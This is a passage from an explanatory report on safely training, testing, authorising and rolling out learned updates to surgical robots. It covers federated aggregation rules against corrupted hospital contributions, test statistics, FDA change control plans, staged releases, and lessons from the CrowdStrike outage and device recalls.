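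The surgical simulation by Hafeez and colleagues, in which federated training nearly matched centralised training, is weaker evidence. It used three simulated hospitals with 100 synthetic samples each, and no robot or patient data. The federated model trained for 50 rounds of five passes through the data, while the centralised model had 15 passes in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of federated learning. The researchers set the difference between hospitals with a parameter from 0 to 1, and accuracy stayed at 91% when it was 0.8. Such a parameter is unlikely to reproduce unexpected differences like the wrist-rotation gap between the real arms.

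The results from physical robots deserve more weight, though stacking cubes is far simpler than surgery. They suggest that makers should check calibration before worrying about which formula to use. Neither study included corrupted contributions.

### When one hospital differs from the rest

Suppose the shared model averages changes from ten hospitals with equal weight, and one number in the model affects how gently the robot pulls. Nine hospitals send a change of 0 for that number. The tenth treats irradiated patients and sends a change of 1, a rare safety correction, so the average is 0.1. If the tenth hospital instead sends a corrupted value of 50, the average becomes 5, and one hospital has moved the shared model five times as far as the genuine correction called for.

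The server could use the median, or middle value, which is 0 in both cases. The median blocks the corruption completely, but it also discards the safety correction. Other common rules have similar effects in this (illustrative) example:

| Rule | What the server does | Nine 0s and a 1 | Nine 0s and a 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all ten changes | 0.1 | 5 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0 | 0 |
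| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the other eight | 0 | 0 |
| Distance-based selection | Picks the change closest to its neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping | Shrinks any change larger than 1 to 1, then averages | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A real model has millions of such numbers. The median and trimmed mean treat each one separately, so the result may not match any hospital's model. Distance-based rules treat a hospital's whole set of changes as a single point. Krum, the best-known of these rules, picks the hospital whose point is closest to a set number of its nearest neighbors.

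The difference between 0.1 and 0 grows over repeated rounds. If nine hospitals keep sending no change and the tenth keeps sending whatever part of its correction is still missing, averaging takes the model about 65% of the way in ten rounds, while the median leaves it where it started. Clipping preserves this gradual progress, but it also lets a corrupted hospital push the model by 0.1 in every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) warns that even with a robust rule such as the median, corrupted changes small enough to pass as normal variation can accumulate over time. It proposes that each hospital smooth its changes across rounds, which makes honest contributions less noisy and corrupted ones easier to spot.

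Losing the correction is not a peculiarity of the median. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a standard definition of robustness. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a contributor that may send anything at all.) For n hospitals, of which up to f may be corrupted, the combined change A must satisfy this condition for every possible group of n − f hospitals:

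(A − m)² ≤ κV

Here m is the average change in the group, V is the variance of its changes, and κ is a fixed number that is smaller for more robust rules. In the example, the nine hospitals that sent 0 form such a group. Their average and variance are both 0, so A must be 0 whatever the tenth hospital sent. Any rule that fully meets this definition must therefore discard the correction. Clipping with a fixed limit keeps the correction only because its guarantee is weaker.

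### What the robust rules assume

All of these rules require an estimate of how many contributions might be bad. If two hospitals send 50 and the server trims only one value from each end, seven 0s and one 50 remain, and the average is 6.25. Chen and colleagues proved that preparing for too few bad contributors can make the error arbitrarily large. Preparing for too many weakens the guarantee. If the server prepares for f̂ bad contributors and there are actually f, the smallest κ that a rule can guarantee is f̂ / (n − f − f̂). With ten honest hospitals, preparing for one bad contributor gives 1/9, and preparing for four gives 4/6, which is six times as large.

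In practice, the number of faulty contributors may change from round to round. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) trained a model to classify tissue images across ten simulated contributors. Some faulty contributors sent deliberately distorted updates, and others trained honestly on images with simulated flaws such as grease spots. Two existing defences always excluded three contributors. When the number with flawed images varied around three, those defences did not detect them reliably, and the shared model performed worse.

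Their own method compares the directions of the changes, ranks the contributors by how unusual they are, and excludes everyone beyond the largest gap in the ranking. It coped with the varying number, but each contributor held a random share of the same image collection, so the honest ones closely resembled one another. Among real hospitals, the largest gap might lie between the specialist hospital and all the others.

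The main weakness of these defences in medicine is that they assume honest hospitals are alike. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that median, trimmed-mean and distance-based rules rely heavily on this assumption. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), corrupted changes become harder to distinguish from honest ones as contributors' data diverge. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a way to screen out corruption while still giving extra influence to the contributors that the shared model serves worst.

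Aggregation rules also have problems when few hospitals contribute. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on real divisions of medical data: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions, and skin images from six centres. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to guard against f bad ones, so four hospitals can't use it to guard against even one. If four hospitals instead trim the highest and lowest values, the average of the remaining two is the median.

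The robust rules gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual changes. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the records. The median gave it about half an equal share of influence. When Malkani weighted the median by the number of records, the hospital's influence fell to zero. In the skin data, the unweighted median gave too little influence to the largest centre, so robust rules don't always work against small hospitals.

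A weighted median is the value with half of the total weight on either side, so a hospital with more than half of the weight always determines it. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the images and therefore determined the shared model alone. Even without corruption, accuracy at another centre fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median. When the largest centre sent corrupted changes, they reduced accuracy by 25.1 percentage points under the weighted median, compared with 3.8 under the unweighted one. Both reductions exclude the accuracy lost because the centre's honest data was missing, which Malkani measured separately by training without the centre.

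Robust rules can also harm a hospital whose results nobody is monitoring. One subtle form of corruption in the heart data lowered performance at the worst-served honest hospital by only 0.3 points under plain averaging but by 9.5 under the median. Malkani found that unweighted clipping offered the best overall compromise. When all contributors were honest, it did about as well as plain averaging or better on all three datasets. When the largest contributor was corrupted, performance fell by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data but by as much as 8.7 on the breast cancer data. These results come from fairly simple diagnostic models, so the same rule may not be best for a robot policy.

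### When privacy methods hide the contributions

Checking a suspect hospital would normally involve inspecting the update it sent. Many federated systems deliberately prevent this because a model change can reveal information about the patients whose data produced it. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the combined result. In the scheme Hafeez and colleagues propose, hospitals encrypt their models, and the server adds them together without decrypting each one.

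If the server in the ten-hospital example sees only a total of 50, it can't tell whether one hospital sent 50 or all ten sent 5. It also can't calculate a median without the individual values. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues identified this problem early on in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). They also showed that an attacker can design a contribution to evade anomaly checks, so giving up privacy to inspect individual contributions would not guarantee detection.

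One compromise is to reveal the totals for small, randomly chosen groups, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed in *SAFELearning*. If the ten hospitals form five pairs, and four pairs total 0 while one totals 50, the search narrows to two hospitals. With only four hospitals in the system, though, it is hard to form groups small enough to be informative but large enough to protect privacy.

*BaFFLe* (2020) instead has the participants judge the combined model, so nobody needs to see the individual changes. This could catch corruption that makes the model worse for many hospitals. It is less suited to protecting a rare correction, because nine of the ten hospitals would see nothing wrong with a model that had lost it.

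Some systems also add random noise to each contribution. If each of the ten hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.32, three times the 0.1 left by the safety correction. Subbaraju and colleagues recognise that a rare correction may be both unusually revealing about a person and unusually important for preventing harm. They recommend measuring privacy and the survival of safety corrections together.

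### Deciding what to accept

Finally, the maker has to decide which contributions to keep and whether the combined model is good enough to move on to testing. This step can also go wrong. The test cases may include no irradiated patients, reviewers may treat the most common surgical technique as the only correct one, and someone with access to the test cases could alter them.

The size of a change is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to establish whether the change is corrupted. A maker can reject a change of 50 if it would require an impossible force, but a change of 1 looks the same whether it is corrupted or valid. To find out, someone has to ask the hospital why it sent the change and look at the cases behind it. This is a good reason to hold unusual contributions for review instead of letting the aggregation rule discard them automatically.

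A maker could use the following checklist. It draws on the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole on surgical robots.

1. Calibrate every contributing robot against the same physical reference, and store the calibration, software version and instrument type with each recording.
2. Compare the recordings with the hospital's operating schedule to find out whether difficult cases are missing.
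3. Have people at different hospitals label a sample of the same recordings, and measure how often they agree.
4. Record the reason for each surgeon's correction, the kind of patient and robot involved, and where the correction may apply. If the reason is unclear, keep the correction at that hospital.
5. Restrict and log access to training data, and keep enough history to trace a bad contribution and remove it later.
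6. Test the model on the same fixed cases before and after local training, and have someone outside the hospital repeat some of the tests.
7. Check that the aggregation rule works for the actual number of hospitals, and that no hospital has enough weight to control the result.
8. Agree before training starts what the privacy method will let reviewers see, and who may examine a suspicious contribution.
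9. Hold unusual contributions for review by an engineer and a surgeon. Build the model with and without each one, and compare the results for every patient group, including rare ones.
10. Tell a hospital if the shared model leaves out its correction, so that its surgeons know not to rely on the robot for those patients.

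## Testing and authorising an update before release

A model built from carefully checked contributions can still be unsafe, because sound contributions may combine badly and averaging may dilute a rare correction. The maker therefore has to test the finished model as a whole. It should freeze the model first, so that hospitals install exactly the version it tested. If engineers retrain the model afterwards, even to fix a problem found in testing, they need to test the new version too.

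### From old cases to the hospital's own robot

The easiest test is to rerun the cases that the maker used for the previous version, along with any failures that hospitals have reported since. The maker should compare the two versions case by case, because a lower total can still include new failures. If the old stitching model fails on 50 of 1,000 test stitches and the new one fails on 30, the new model may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 40 and caused 20. Those 20 new failures would need an explanation, especially if they all involved the same kind of tissue.

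Developers see these old cases repeatedly and tend to adjust a model until it passes them. The next test should therefore use recordings that were not used in training or tuning. The safest approach is to hold back all recordings from some patients, and preferably from some hospitals. If images from one operation appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising that operation.

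Recordings work well for testing a model that identifies objects in a video, but they are less useful for one that moves an instrument, because a recording can't show how the tissue would have responded to a different pull. A simulator can show this, and it can also repeat one stitch on tissue of many different stiffnesses or with a delayed camera feed. But a simulator includes only the hazards that its programmers thought of, and success in simulation may not carry over to real machines. In the study by Duan and colleagues, federated training worked much better in simulation than on physical arms, although the tasks also differed.

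Bench and tissue trials add real motors, instruments and materials. For the type of surgical robot that Virtual Incision brought to market in 2024, the FDA requires makers to test movement accuracy, instrument reliability, the effects of heat on tissue and performance with compatible devices, according to FDA rules republished by the consultancy Innolitics. For one version of the da Vinci SP, Intuitive also simulated clinical use in a pig model, as Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator* records. These tests concern whole robots, so they are only an analogy for testing learned updates. A maker that retrains a policy would have to decide which of the physical tests to repeat.

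The last test should take place at the hospital that will use the update, because its equipment may differ from the maker's. For example, if a hospital's force sensor reads 10% low, a robot there that aims for a pull of 2 newtons will pull with about 2.2. Tests on the maker's robots would not show this error, but a technician with an accurate force gauge could find it in minutes.

A hospital could start this acceptance test by confirming which version it has received and checking the robot's calibration. Its surgeons would then stitch practice tissue with the old and new versions, using the hospital's own cameras, needles and thread. A hospital that treats irradiated patients should include practice tissue that is stiff and tears easily. Staff should also trigger a fault, check that the robot enters its safe state, and practise freeing the instruments and finishing by hand. The hospital should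 keep the old version in use until a surgeon and an engineer have both accepted the new one.

### Results for the worst-affected hospital

Suppose one of the 40 hospitals with the stitching robot is a cancer centre, and half its operations involve irradiated tissue. At the failure rates in the original example, the update would raise the centre's overall failure rate from about 7% to about 21%. The centre would be right to refuse the update, even though the maker could truthfully report that it prevents two in five failures across the fleet.

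For this reason, the maker should report results for the worst-affected hospital and patient group as well as the average. The cancer centre can't learn much from the average, because it needs to know how the new version performs on patients like its own and how many such patients the maker tested.

The worst result among many hospitals may also be due to chance. Suppose the maker runs 50 test cases from each of the 40 hospitals, and the true failure rate is 3% everywhere. There is still about an even chance that at least one hospital will have five or more failures, a rate of at least 10%. The maker can decide before the test what result would block the release, then run fresh cases for any hospital that reaches that limit. It shouldn't dismiss a bad result as chance, because 50 cases are too few to show that the hospital is safe.

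### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a robot goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives the following limits:

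| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14%, or one in 7 |
| 100 | 3%, or one in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or one in 334 |
| 5,990 | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 |

In the earlier estimate of harm from a faulty update, the added risk was one in 2,000. Ruling out a failure rate above that level takes about 5,990 trials without a failure. A hospital that does ten operations a week would need more than 11 years to perform that many, so its acceptance test can find a badly calibrated sensor but can't rule out a rare fault. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 9,500 trials in total to support the same limit.

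A version with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 5,990 trials. If a maker tests up to ten such versions and releases the first to pass, it has about a 40% chance of releasing one of them. A maker should therefore disclose how many versions it tested as well as the result for the version it chose.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the operations that the robot will perform. Simulated trials often aren't independent. A maker might run 6,000 of them by creating 60 simulated patients and varying the lighting and needle position 100 times for each. If the model can handle one patient's tissue, it will probably handle that tissue in most of the variations. A rough formula for the effective number of trials is:

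effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of trials per patient, and r is the correlation between results for the same patient. With m = 100 and r = 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the 6,000 trials give about as much information as 550 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 180. If every variation for a patient gave the same result, the 6,000 trials would count as only 60, and the limit would be one in 20. Recordings have the same problem, because thousands of video frames may come from a few operations.

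No formula can correct for a simulator that leaves out the relevant hazard. If simulated tissue never tears, a million successful simulated trials provide no evidence about whether the robot would tear real tissue. Physical trials can show whether the simulator's predictions hold on the materials tested, but the maker has to judge how far those results apply to patients.

Surgery also has complications whatever the robot does, so thousands of operations in a row without one are unlikely. The maker then has to compare the new version's failure rate with the old one's, which takes far more data. Suppose the old version has one serious event per 1,000 operations and the new one has 1.5, again one extra event per 2,000. The maker would need about 78,000 operations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Few makers could run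 a trial of that size before release.

Small tests are much better at finding a large problem in a group that someone has thought to test. Suppose the maker tests the new stitching model on 20 samples of irradiated tissue and blocks the release if five or more stitches fail. At the new failure rate of 40%, this rule would block the update about 95% of the time. At the old rate of 10%, it would cause a false alarm only about 4% of the time. A test on the fleet's usual mix of patients would need about 1,000 trials to include 20 on irradiated tissue, and the eight or so failures among those 20 would be easy to miss if the overall results had improved. A maker with a limited budget should therefore spend part of it testing the groups it has most reason to worry about.

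### Advance authorisation and the Maestro clearance

Many software changes to surgical robots go through their own 510(k). Innolitics lists one for changes to the algorithms that control the da Vinci SP's instruments. Another, from November 2023, covers a feature Intuitive added to let surgeons adjust the depth of the point around which the SP's arm pivots. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared it based on software, usability and life testing, without clinical data. Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System, da Vinci X Surgical System* reports that bench testing alone was enough for software that connects the da Vinci X and Xi to a cloud service for surgeons' preferences and remote configuration. None of these records describes a learned update.

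Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA instead reviews a planned type of change, and the tests it must pass, before the maker builds the new version. In June 2026, the FDA published a classification for medical imaging measurement software that uses machine learning, and the name of the device type mentions such a plan (FDA's *CDRH New* (2026)).

One such plan covers Moon Surgical's Maestro, a surgical robot with two arms that hold a laparoscope (a camera for keyhole surgery) and instruments. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand, and the arms keep them in place when the surgeon lets go. Its ScoPilot feature uses a learned model to find surgical instruments in the video and, on the surgeon's command, moves the camera to follow one. In clearance K250984, FDA (2025) authorised two kinds of change to that model. Moon Surgical may retrain it on new data to detect the existing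 types of instrument more accurately and recognise more brands. The company may also add one new type, the cautery hook, which cuts and seals tissue with heat.

An updated model must go through the same tests as the earlier one and meet equivalent performance requirements. For the earlier model, Moon Surgical tuned the settings by repeatedly training on part of the data and checking the results on the rest. It then tested the model on separate videos that included brands of instrument absent from the training data. The company measured average precision and average recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the instruments in view that the model detects.

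For both measures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet the company's specification, which is stricter than requiring the measured score to meet it. If the specification were 90% recall (the real figure is not public), a model that found 460 of 500 instruments, or 92%, would fail because the interval extends to just under 90%. A model that found 1,840 of 2,000 would also score 92%, but it would pass because the lower end would be about 91%. The rule gives the company a reason to collect a large test set. However, a model with a strong average could pass and still often miss one brand.

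Moon Surgical must tell users about each model update through a release note and a new user manual, and one of its employees must install the new version. Manual installation slows the spread of a bad update and would be a good time for an acceptance test, though the plan's public description doesn't mention one. The same clearance covers 5G and Wi-Fi on Maestro, but only for sending out telemetry and event logs. Since the detection model learns from video, the training data presumably reaches the company by another route.

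Moon Surgical needs a new 510(k) for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and FDA warns that failing to submit one would break the law. The plan doesn't include changes to Maestro's limits on speed, acceleration and motor force, or to the brakes that stop the arms after a fault. A bad update could point the camera at the wrong place and distract the surgeon, but those limits would still apply. A similar plan for the stitching robot would carry more risk, because that robot's policy sets how hard it pulls on a patient's tissue.

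Moon Surgical's public summary leaves out much of what a hospital would want to know. It gives no required scores, test results or dataset sizes, and no breakdown by brand or hospital. It also doesn't specify where the new training data will come from, how often the company may retrain the model, or whether some hospitals will receive an update before others. The FDA reviewed the plan, but the details of the tests are in a modification protocol that is not public, so outsiders can't judge from the summary how demanding the tests are.

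The company also skipped usability validation for this submission, arguing that the modification is not user-facing and adds no risk. That makes sense for a wireless link that sends out logs. It would be less convincing for a retrained model, because surgeons learn from experience when the camera tends to lose an instrument, and a new version may lose it at different moments.

In June 2026, Moon Surgical (2026) announced version 2.7 of the software, saying it expanded Maestro from a single AI capability to a multi-model platform. It is unconfirmed how version 2.7 was authorised. The 2025 plan covers only ScoPilot's detection model, so it could not have authorised new AI functions that might significantly affect safety. Hospitals considering the new version should ask which clearance covers each function and whether the company has retrained any model under the plan.

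### The dispute over change control plans

The main argument for these plans is speed. The FDA took 88 days to clear the Maestro submission. If the stitching robot's maker had to wait that long to release a correction and left the faulty version running, about 30 more stitches would fail on irradiated tissue. The maker could avoid many of these failures by rolling back the update, but other patients would then lose its benefits. A plan would let the maker release the correction as soon as the new version passed the agreed tests. Agreeing the tests in advance also makes it harder for the maker to choose easier ones after seeing the results.

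Bad updates can be released just as quickly. The original stitching update might have passed its agreed tests and reached 40 hospitals without anyone at the FDA reviewing the results. A fixed plan can also become outdated as surgeons adopt new techniques and hospitals treat different patients. Performance could also decline over repeated updates. If a plan allowed each version to score one percentage point below the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without violating the plan. Maestro's plan should prevent this decline, provided its performance requirements stay fixed.

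The case for a fresh review depends largely on whether it would find what the agreed tests missed. A reviewer who saw only the stitching robot's average would probably clear the update too, while one who asked for results on irradiated tissue would probably stop it. But the FDA could have written that test into the plan. A fresh review is most valuable, and a plan written in advance least reliable, when an update changes something nobody anticipated.

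SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper that current device categories were designed for products with fixed functions. It favours thorough review for high-risk tools and a lighter burden for low-risk ones. By that standard, Maestro's plan looks reasonable, since its learned model only guides a camera, at the surgeon's command. Advance authorisation is harder to justify for a model that controls a needle, unless the plan requires tissue trials and sets separate limits for vulnerable patients. Specialists are still debating which PCCPs are acceptable and how to validate continuously learning models, both topics at the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026).

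### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance and workshop

The FDA's September 2026 draft appears to be its first formal guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. The 50-page document covers what makers should submit before selling a robot. According to Kelly, it sets out criteria for software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, system stability, delay, instrument control, clinical data, labelling and training. Kelly's list is not exhaustive and does not include learned updates as a separate topic. The FDA may still change the draft.

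The draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them (Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026)). The draft would probably cover the stitching robot while a surgeon guides each stitch and the model only adjusts the tension. A series of learned updates could later let the robot place stitches by itself, which might take it outside the draft's scope without any change to its hardware.

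RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The trade group AdvaMed asked in November for a more risk-based and less prescriptive version, according to Targeted News Service. A risk-based approach could spare makers from repeating every physical test after a minor retraining. Weaker cybersecurity requirements would be harder to defend for networked robots, because one compromised update server can reach a whole fleet. Clear rules on how much simulated trials should count would keep makers and reviewers from having to argue the question case by case.

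The workshop of 2–3 December covered the robots that the draft leaves out. Its agenda included terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy. The FDA organised the workshop to improve its own understanding, so the workshop created no new requirements for testing updates. More guidance may follow, as AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

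In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten describes it as "a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy" in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. The paper is not specific to robots, but it raises a problem that robot makers may soon face. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the problem is that when a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, that company may change the model on its own initiative. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information, but device makers would remain responsible for showing that their products are safe and effective.

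If several robot makers built their policies on the same general model, one change by the model's developer could affect competing brands at once. Each maker would need a contract that prohibits unannounced changes, and would have to treat every new version of the model as an update to its own robot and run the full series of tests.

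## Releasing an update in stages

Tests before release can't rule out rare faults, but a maker can limit the harm from any that remain by releasing an update in stages. There appears to be no public account of a staged release of a learned update to surgical robots, so the methods here come from ordinary software. The best-documented lesson comes from a 2024 outage that followed a release with no stages.

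### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The company releases new versions of Falcon and, more often, small files that specify what suspicious behaviour the program should look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released one of these files "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file was only meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It went to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed.

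CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. The company had added the template in February to detect a certain family of attacks. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the test cases and the first few files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the rules in the July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs.

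CrowdStrike had tested the template's first rule in the running program but relied on the checker for later ones. The company regarded the files as configuration data, not code. A robot maker could make the same mistake with a retrained model, which is also a file of numbers that an unchanged program reads.

The company concluded that it should release every such file in stages. A new file must now pass a canary test, an early trial meant to expose problems before they affect most customers. It then goes to successively larger groups of computers, called rings. After each step the company waits and collects data, and it withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when to install these files. The July fault crashed a computer the next time Windows sent a common type of notification, so even a small first ring would almost certainly have exposed it.

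*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals by scanning their internet addresses. The researchers were already running these scans every few hours to watch for ransomware, so they could compare 19 July with the two weeks before it. They counted a disruption when unusually few of a hospital's addresses responded, or when its public link to patient records stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34%. Outages of the record links rose from an average of six a day to 128.

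The disruptions affected 1,098 services. The researchers classed 239 of them as patient-facing, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Among organisations whose record links failed, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. Some services at other hospitals took more than two days to recover, partly because technicians had to repair each computer by hand.

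The data came largely from hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software, so the 34% may not hold for US hospitals in general. An address that stops responding suggests that staff have lost a system, but no hospital confirmed the findings. The study did not measure harm to patients or look at surgical robots. The study is good evidence that one unstaged update can disrupt hundreds of hospitals in a morning, but it is only an analogy for a learned update.

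### Setting up the stages

A maker can begin with silent running, in which the new model receives live data from the operating room and calculates what it would do while the old version controls the robot. If the new stitching model would have pulled with 2.6 newtons where the old one used 2, a surgeon can watch the video and judge whether the tissue would have held, but can't be sure because the stronger pull never happened.

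Silent running also carries some risk. CrowdStrike's file was meant only to gather data, but it still crashed computers. A second model could also crash or slow down a robot's computer, so the maker should start silent running on a few robots too.

The first hospitals to use the new version on patients should be few enough to limit any harm but varied enough for problems to show up. Across the 40 hospitals with the stitching robot, about eight operations a week involve irradiated tissue. Suppose the cancer centre performs five of them. Four of the other hospitals would together perform only about one every three weeks, so a month without problems there would provide almost no evidence about irradiated patients. Adding the cancer centre would provide about 20 of these operations in four weeks. If the hospitals that volunteer are all large teaching centres with expert surgeons, the update may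 also look safer than it will be elsewhere.

The maker should write the stop conditions before it sees any results, because people who have worked on an update for months will be tempted to explain away bad ones. Some conditions need no statistics. The release should stop for investigation after any injury that the robot's movement could have caused, or after an unexplained loss of contact with several robots, since a crashed robot may be unable to report the crash.

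Other conditions for stopping the release need a numerical limit. Suppose surgeons normally take over from the robot in 2% of operations (an illustrative rate). The maker would then expect about 12 takeovers in a first stage of 600 operations. If it stops the release at 20 takeovers, it has about a 2% chance of stopping a version that is no worse than the old one, and about a 98% chance of stopping one that raises the takeover rate to 5%. The maker should also decide who can stop the release. One engineer on duty should be enough to stop it, while restarting could require agreement from a surgeon and the maker's safety team.

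### How many operations reveal a fault

In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 robots each perform two operations a day, and an update causes one additional serious event per 2,000 operations. As with clean tests, it takes about 5,990 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. A smaller first group takes longer to reach that number, but the fault harms fewer patients while the maker recognises and stops it. The table assumes that recognising and stopping the fault takes five more days.

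| Robots with the update | Operations a day | Days to reach 5,990 operations | Expected further events in five more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 150 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 5 |

Staging an update limits the harm a rare fault causes while the maker responds. On average, the first harmful event comes after 2,000 operations, whether 20 robots perform them or 1,000. If that event alerts the maker, who takes five days to respond, the expected total is about 1.1 events with 20 robots and 6 with 1,000. The difference comes entirely from the operations performed during those five days.

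Staging is much more valuable against severe faults. If the update harms one patient in 20, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within 59 operations, which 20 robots would perform in about a day and a half. Over the next five days, the fault would harm about ten more patients if only those 20 robots had the update, compared with 500 if the maker had updated the whole fleet.

This suggests a short stage with few robots, followed by a larger one. Suppose the maker updates 20 robots for 15 days, then 100 robots for another 15, and then the rest. The first stage covers 600 operations and has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that harms one patient in 200. The two stages together cover 3,600 operations and have about an 83% chance of revealing the fault that harms one in 2,000. That leaves a 17% chance that this fault will reach the whole fleet undetected, so the maker has to keep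 monitoring the robots after the last stage.

Waiting longer in the first stage would reduce that chance, but it would also delay a better version for other patients. If a sound update prevents one serious event per 20,000 operations, the 30-day plan would leave 56,400 operations without it, resulting in about three events that it would have prevented. Keeping the update on 20 robots for 150 days would raise those figures to 294,000 operations and about 15 events. A maker that expects only one update in 50 to be faulty would find it hard to justify the longer wait.

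Harm that appears late makes every stage longer. If a stitch can fail a week after surgery, the maker has to wait a week after the last operation of each stage before judging the results. The 30-day plan then takes 44 days, and patients keep having operations with the new version in the meantime.

### Keeping some robots on the old version

These calculations assume that the maker can tell which events the update caused. If serious events rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 operations after an update, the cause might be the new model, a new brand of surgical thread or a run of sicker patients. If serious events also rise among robots still on the old version, the update probably isn't the cause.

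Choosing at random which hospitals wait makes the comparison fairer. Otherwise the most eager hospitals will update first, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. It's better to assign whole hospitals than single robots, because a surgeon who moves between two robots that pull the thread differently could make mistakes that neither version would cause alone.

Detecting that rise in serious events requires 78,000 operations per version, which would take 78 days with 500 robots on each. If the maker keeps only 100 robots on the old version and updates the other 900, detection would take about six months. A comparison group is therefore too slow to give early warning of a small rise in common complications, though it can confirm one later. It can detect changes in frequent events, such as takeovers and failed stitches, much sooner.

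The maker also shouldn't keep a group on the old version once it has good evidence that the new one is safer.

### The recall of 12 da Vinci 5 consoles

In November 2025, Intuitive began a recall of da Vinci 5 surgeon consoles running software version P1.2.1. After a software release, an error could make interface content disappear from an external monitor or the monitor on the robot's equipment tower. RegDataLab (2026), which compiles recall records, lists just 12 consoles, in six states. The FDA classified the recall as Class II, meaning that the product may cause temporary or reversible health problems and that the chance of serious harm is remote (ItsRecalled, *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls Da Vinci 5 ASSY, DV5 CONSOLE, IS5000*).

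The 12 recalled consoles were a small part of the fleet. Nine months earlier, Intuitive had recalled 439 consoles with the same catalogue number over faulty pedal springs, according to RegDataLab (2025). The public records don't explain why the software recall covered so few. A staged release may have caught the error early, as Intuitive had introduced Network CCM two months before the recall. Or perhaps only those consoles had a certain combination of monitors, or few hospitals had installed the version. The records also don't show whether the consoles received it over a network. The recall confirms that new software can introduce a fault on surgical robots already in use, but it isn't evidence that staging worked, and it didn't involve a learned update.

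A hospital could ask Intuitive how many consoles had P1.2.1 on the day the recall began and how the company chose them.

### The case for speed

Robots that wait for an update keep any faults it would fix. Another RegDataLab (2026) record describes 47 da Vinci 5 viewer displays that left the factory with outdated firmware. A surgeon could lose the 3D view, or the entire view, without warning while the instruments stayed active.

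Delaying an update is most dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. Robots still waiting for the fix are running software that the maker knows to be unsafe. Once the fix is released, attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Delaying a learned update is less dangerous because the robots usually stay on a version that has worked well.

The emergency fixes for PHP in October 2026 show the dangers of both delay and haste. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of a memory flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each might break other software or create new problems, and fear of choosing wrongly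 repeatedly stalled the work over months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

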